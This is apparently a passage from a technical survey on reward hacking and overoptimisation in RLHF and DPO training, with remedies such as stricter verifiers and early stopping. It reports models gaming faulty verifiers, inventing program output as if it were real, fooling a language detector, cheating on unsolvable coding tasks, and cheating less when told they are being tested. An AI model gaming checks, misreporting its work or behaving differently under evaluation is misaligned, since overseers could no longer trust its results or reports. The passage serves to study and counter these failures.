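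When a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Rule-based checkers can also fail. In a study of logic puzzles that used one, the measured reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250.

Exploitation is not inevitable, and the loose MBPP tests did not cause it. Other test suites leave more room for it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two collections of real software repairs. The audit found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted a wrong repair.

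Exploits can also pass from one model to the next through training data. In another study from the survey, only two of eight models learned to exploit a coding task through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models to imitate traces, just 1.2% of which contained an exploit, before applying reinforcement learning. Two of the six began exploiting the task within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Iterative preference optimisation carries a similar risk, because every round trains on the previous model's output.

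Reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour outside the training task. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack their rewards also showed more misaligned behaviour on separate tests, while models that never learned to hack them showed no increase.

Leading models still exploit faulty tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no legitimate solution, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card (safety report) from its developer, Anthropic. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20.0%. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated on 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. These figures give little evidence about which part of the training was responsible.

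### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation means that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers first studied it in training against a learned reward model, where the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. DPO may still overoptimise, even though it has no such model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods such as DPO. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the related loss SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence from the reference policy grew, quality rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs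 peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were three times $b$, the peak would be at $d = 7.4$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55.

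The cause is that the loss compares only the outputs in the preference dataset, a tiny share of those possible, and doesn't determine how likely the policy is to write any others. Suppose one pair prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. A policy that writes each of them half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always writes a third, unjudged output, $y_3$. Preferred outputs can also become less likely during DPO training, which is another sign that the loss leaves these probabilities undetermined.

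For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly correlated much with summary quality, so these training statistics did not reveal the decline. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO held up better than the other losses. Correcting for length changed the curves, but quality still rose and then fell. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later introduced a method that relaxes the penalty adaptively, which reached higher peak quality than DPO.

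Those experiments used a fixed dataset. With fresh samples, the judge scores the model's newly favoured outputs in the next round, which should help if it can recognise the bad ones. If the verifier has a fault, fresh samples only supply more examples that exploit it.

### Which choices between rounds helped

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied repeated rounds of training in which both the policy and the reward model change. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter model compared the answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO to optimise the policy against it.

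After one round, true quality collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the measured and true rewards were much closer, but a gap remained. The gains had flattened after the third round.

The results depended heavily on what the researchers carried over from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging several reward models was no better than using the newest one, except when the reward models were larger.

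Recovery from overoptimisation depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, an overoptimised policy did not recover, even with a better reward model. Starting partway between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

Iterative DPO on task feedback usually continues from the latest model, which is the riskier choice. It also tends to keep the same verifier, so a fault that the model learns to exploit in round 1 is still there in round 4. A judge or a test suite with poor coverage therefore needs updating, unlike an exact answer key.

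### What happens to the intermediate tokens

When a model learns to exploit errors in its feedback, its reasoning text changes as well as its answers. If the judge favours length, the model pads its reasoning. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening with nothing after it, and the judge still accepted them.

The text can also stop showing how the model reached its answer. In the "python" runs, the model invented program output and presented it as the result of a real calculation. A model can also change its text to satisfy the checker while still answering correctly. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to reason in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still got better at arithmetic.

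A verifier that checks only the final result, for example against an answer key, does not directly reward reasoning for looking convincing. It can still reward faulty reasoning that leads to a correct result.

Labels on the thoughts can correct faulty steps, but they also give the model a second scorer to exploit. In one experiment from the survey, researchers trained a policy against a model that scores reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's responses then removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so much of the gain came from wording. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on such a scorer's ratings fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K.

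It is safer to keep the result as the main label and use the step scorer sparingly. One study used the scorer only when every attempt at a problem had failed, which avoided the exploitation. Step labels from rollouts are also harder for the model to exploit through wording, because they depend on whether the continuation reaches the right answer.

Reading a model's thoughts to catch exploitation has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

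### Weighing the remedies

Better verifiers address the cause of these exploits. In the logic study, a stricter checker kept the gap between measured and true reward near zero. Other researchers strengthened the programs that grade agents, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. However, accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide for choosing a verifier, because a verifier can do well on ordinary answers and still have a fault that the model will learn to exploit during training.

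Retraining the verifier helps when the model keeps discovering new faults in it. One group retrained a judge on the exploits they had found. Wrong acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. A new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so retraining once is not enough.

An accurate verifier can be useful even if developers can run it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and an exact one. Using the exact one every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Since the faulty verifier then accepted everything, only the exact one still affected learning. The natural equivalent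 in iterative DPO would be to recheck a share of the winners with an exact verifier before each round, though none of these studies tested that.

*Shallow Beliefs* also reports on a remedy for the wider effects, known as inoculation prompting. The training prompt describes the exploit as acceptable behaviour, so that learning it does not teach the model to misbehave in general. Models trained this way scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Training on documents that expressed the same idea instilled the belief but did not give the same protection. Researchers at Anthropic caution that it may be hard to choose effective prompts in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. The method limits how far bad behaviour spreads but does not fix the fault in the verifier.

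Held-out checks show whether a remedy is needed, but they must use a different verifier from the one in training, or they will miss the same exploit. In the worked example, real accuracy is still rising after round 2, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. The gap between the verifier's 66% and the real 30% reveals it. Rechecking 100 winners by hand in each round would also reveal it, since the share of wrong winners rises from 17% to 38% after one round, a difference of more than three standard errors.

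Such checks become less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in a test environment with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but Anthropic's own audits point the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices.

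Early stopping limits the damage if it happens soon enough. The summarisation runs often peaked a quarter of the way through the data, so one check at the end of each round may be too late, and saving several versions of the model within a round is safer. Stopping works best against a gradual decline, but it cannot supply an ability that the model never learned because an exploit had already removed the training signal.

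The amount of feedback also suggests when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much $M$ comparisons can improve a policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point:

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving further than 8.7 from the starting model cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful distance to 11.0 and raise the limit by 12%.

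This form of curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments selected or reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a stopping rule. The relevant distance is the total over all rounds, even if each round resets the reference.
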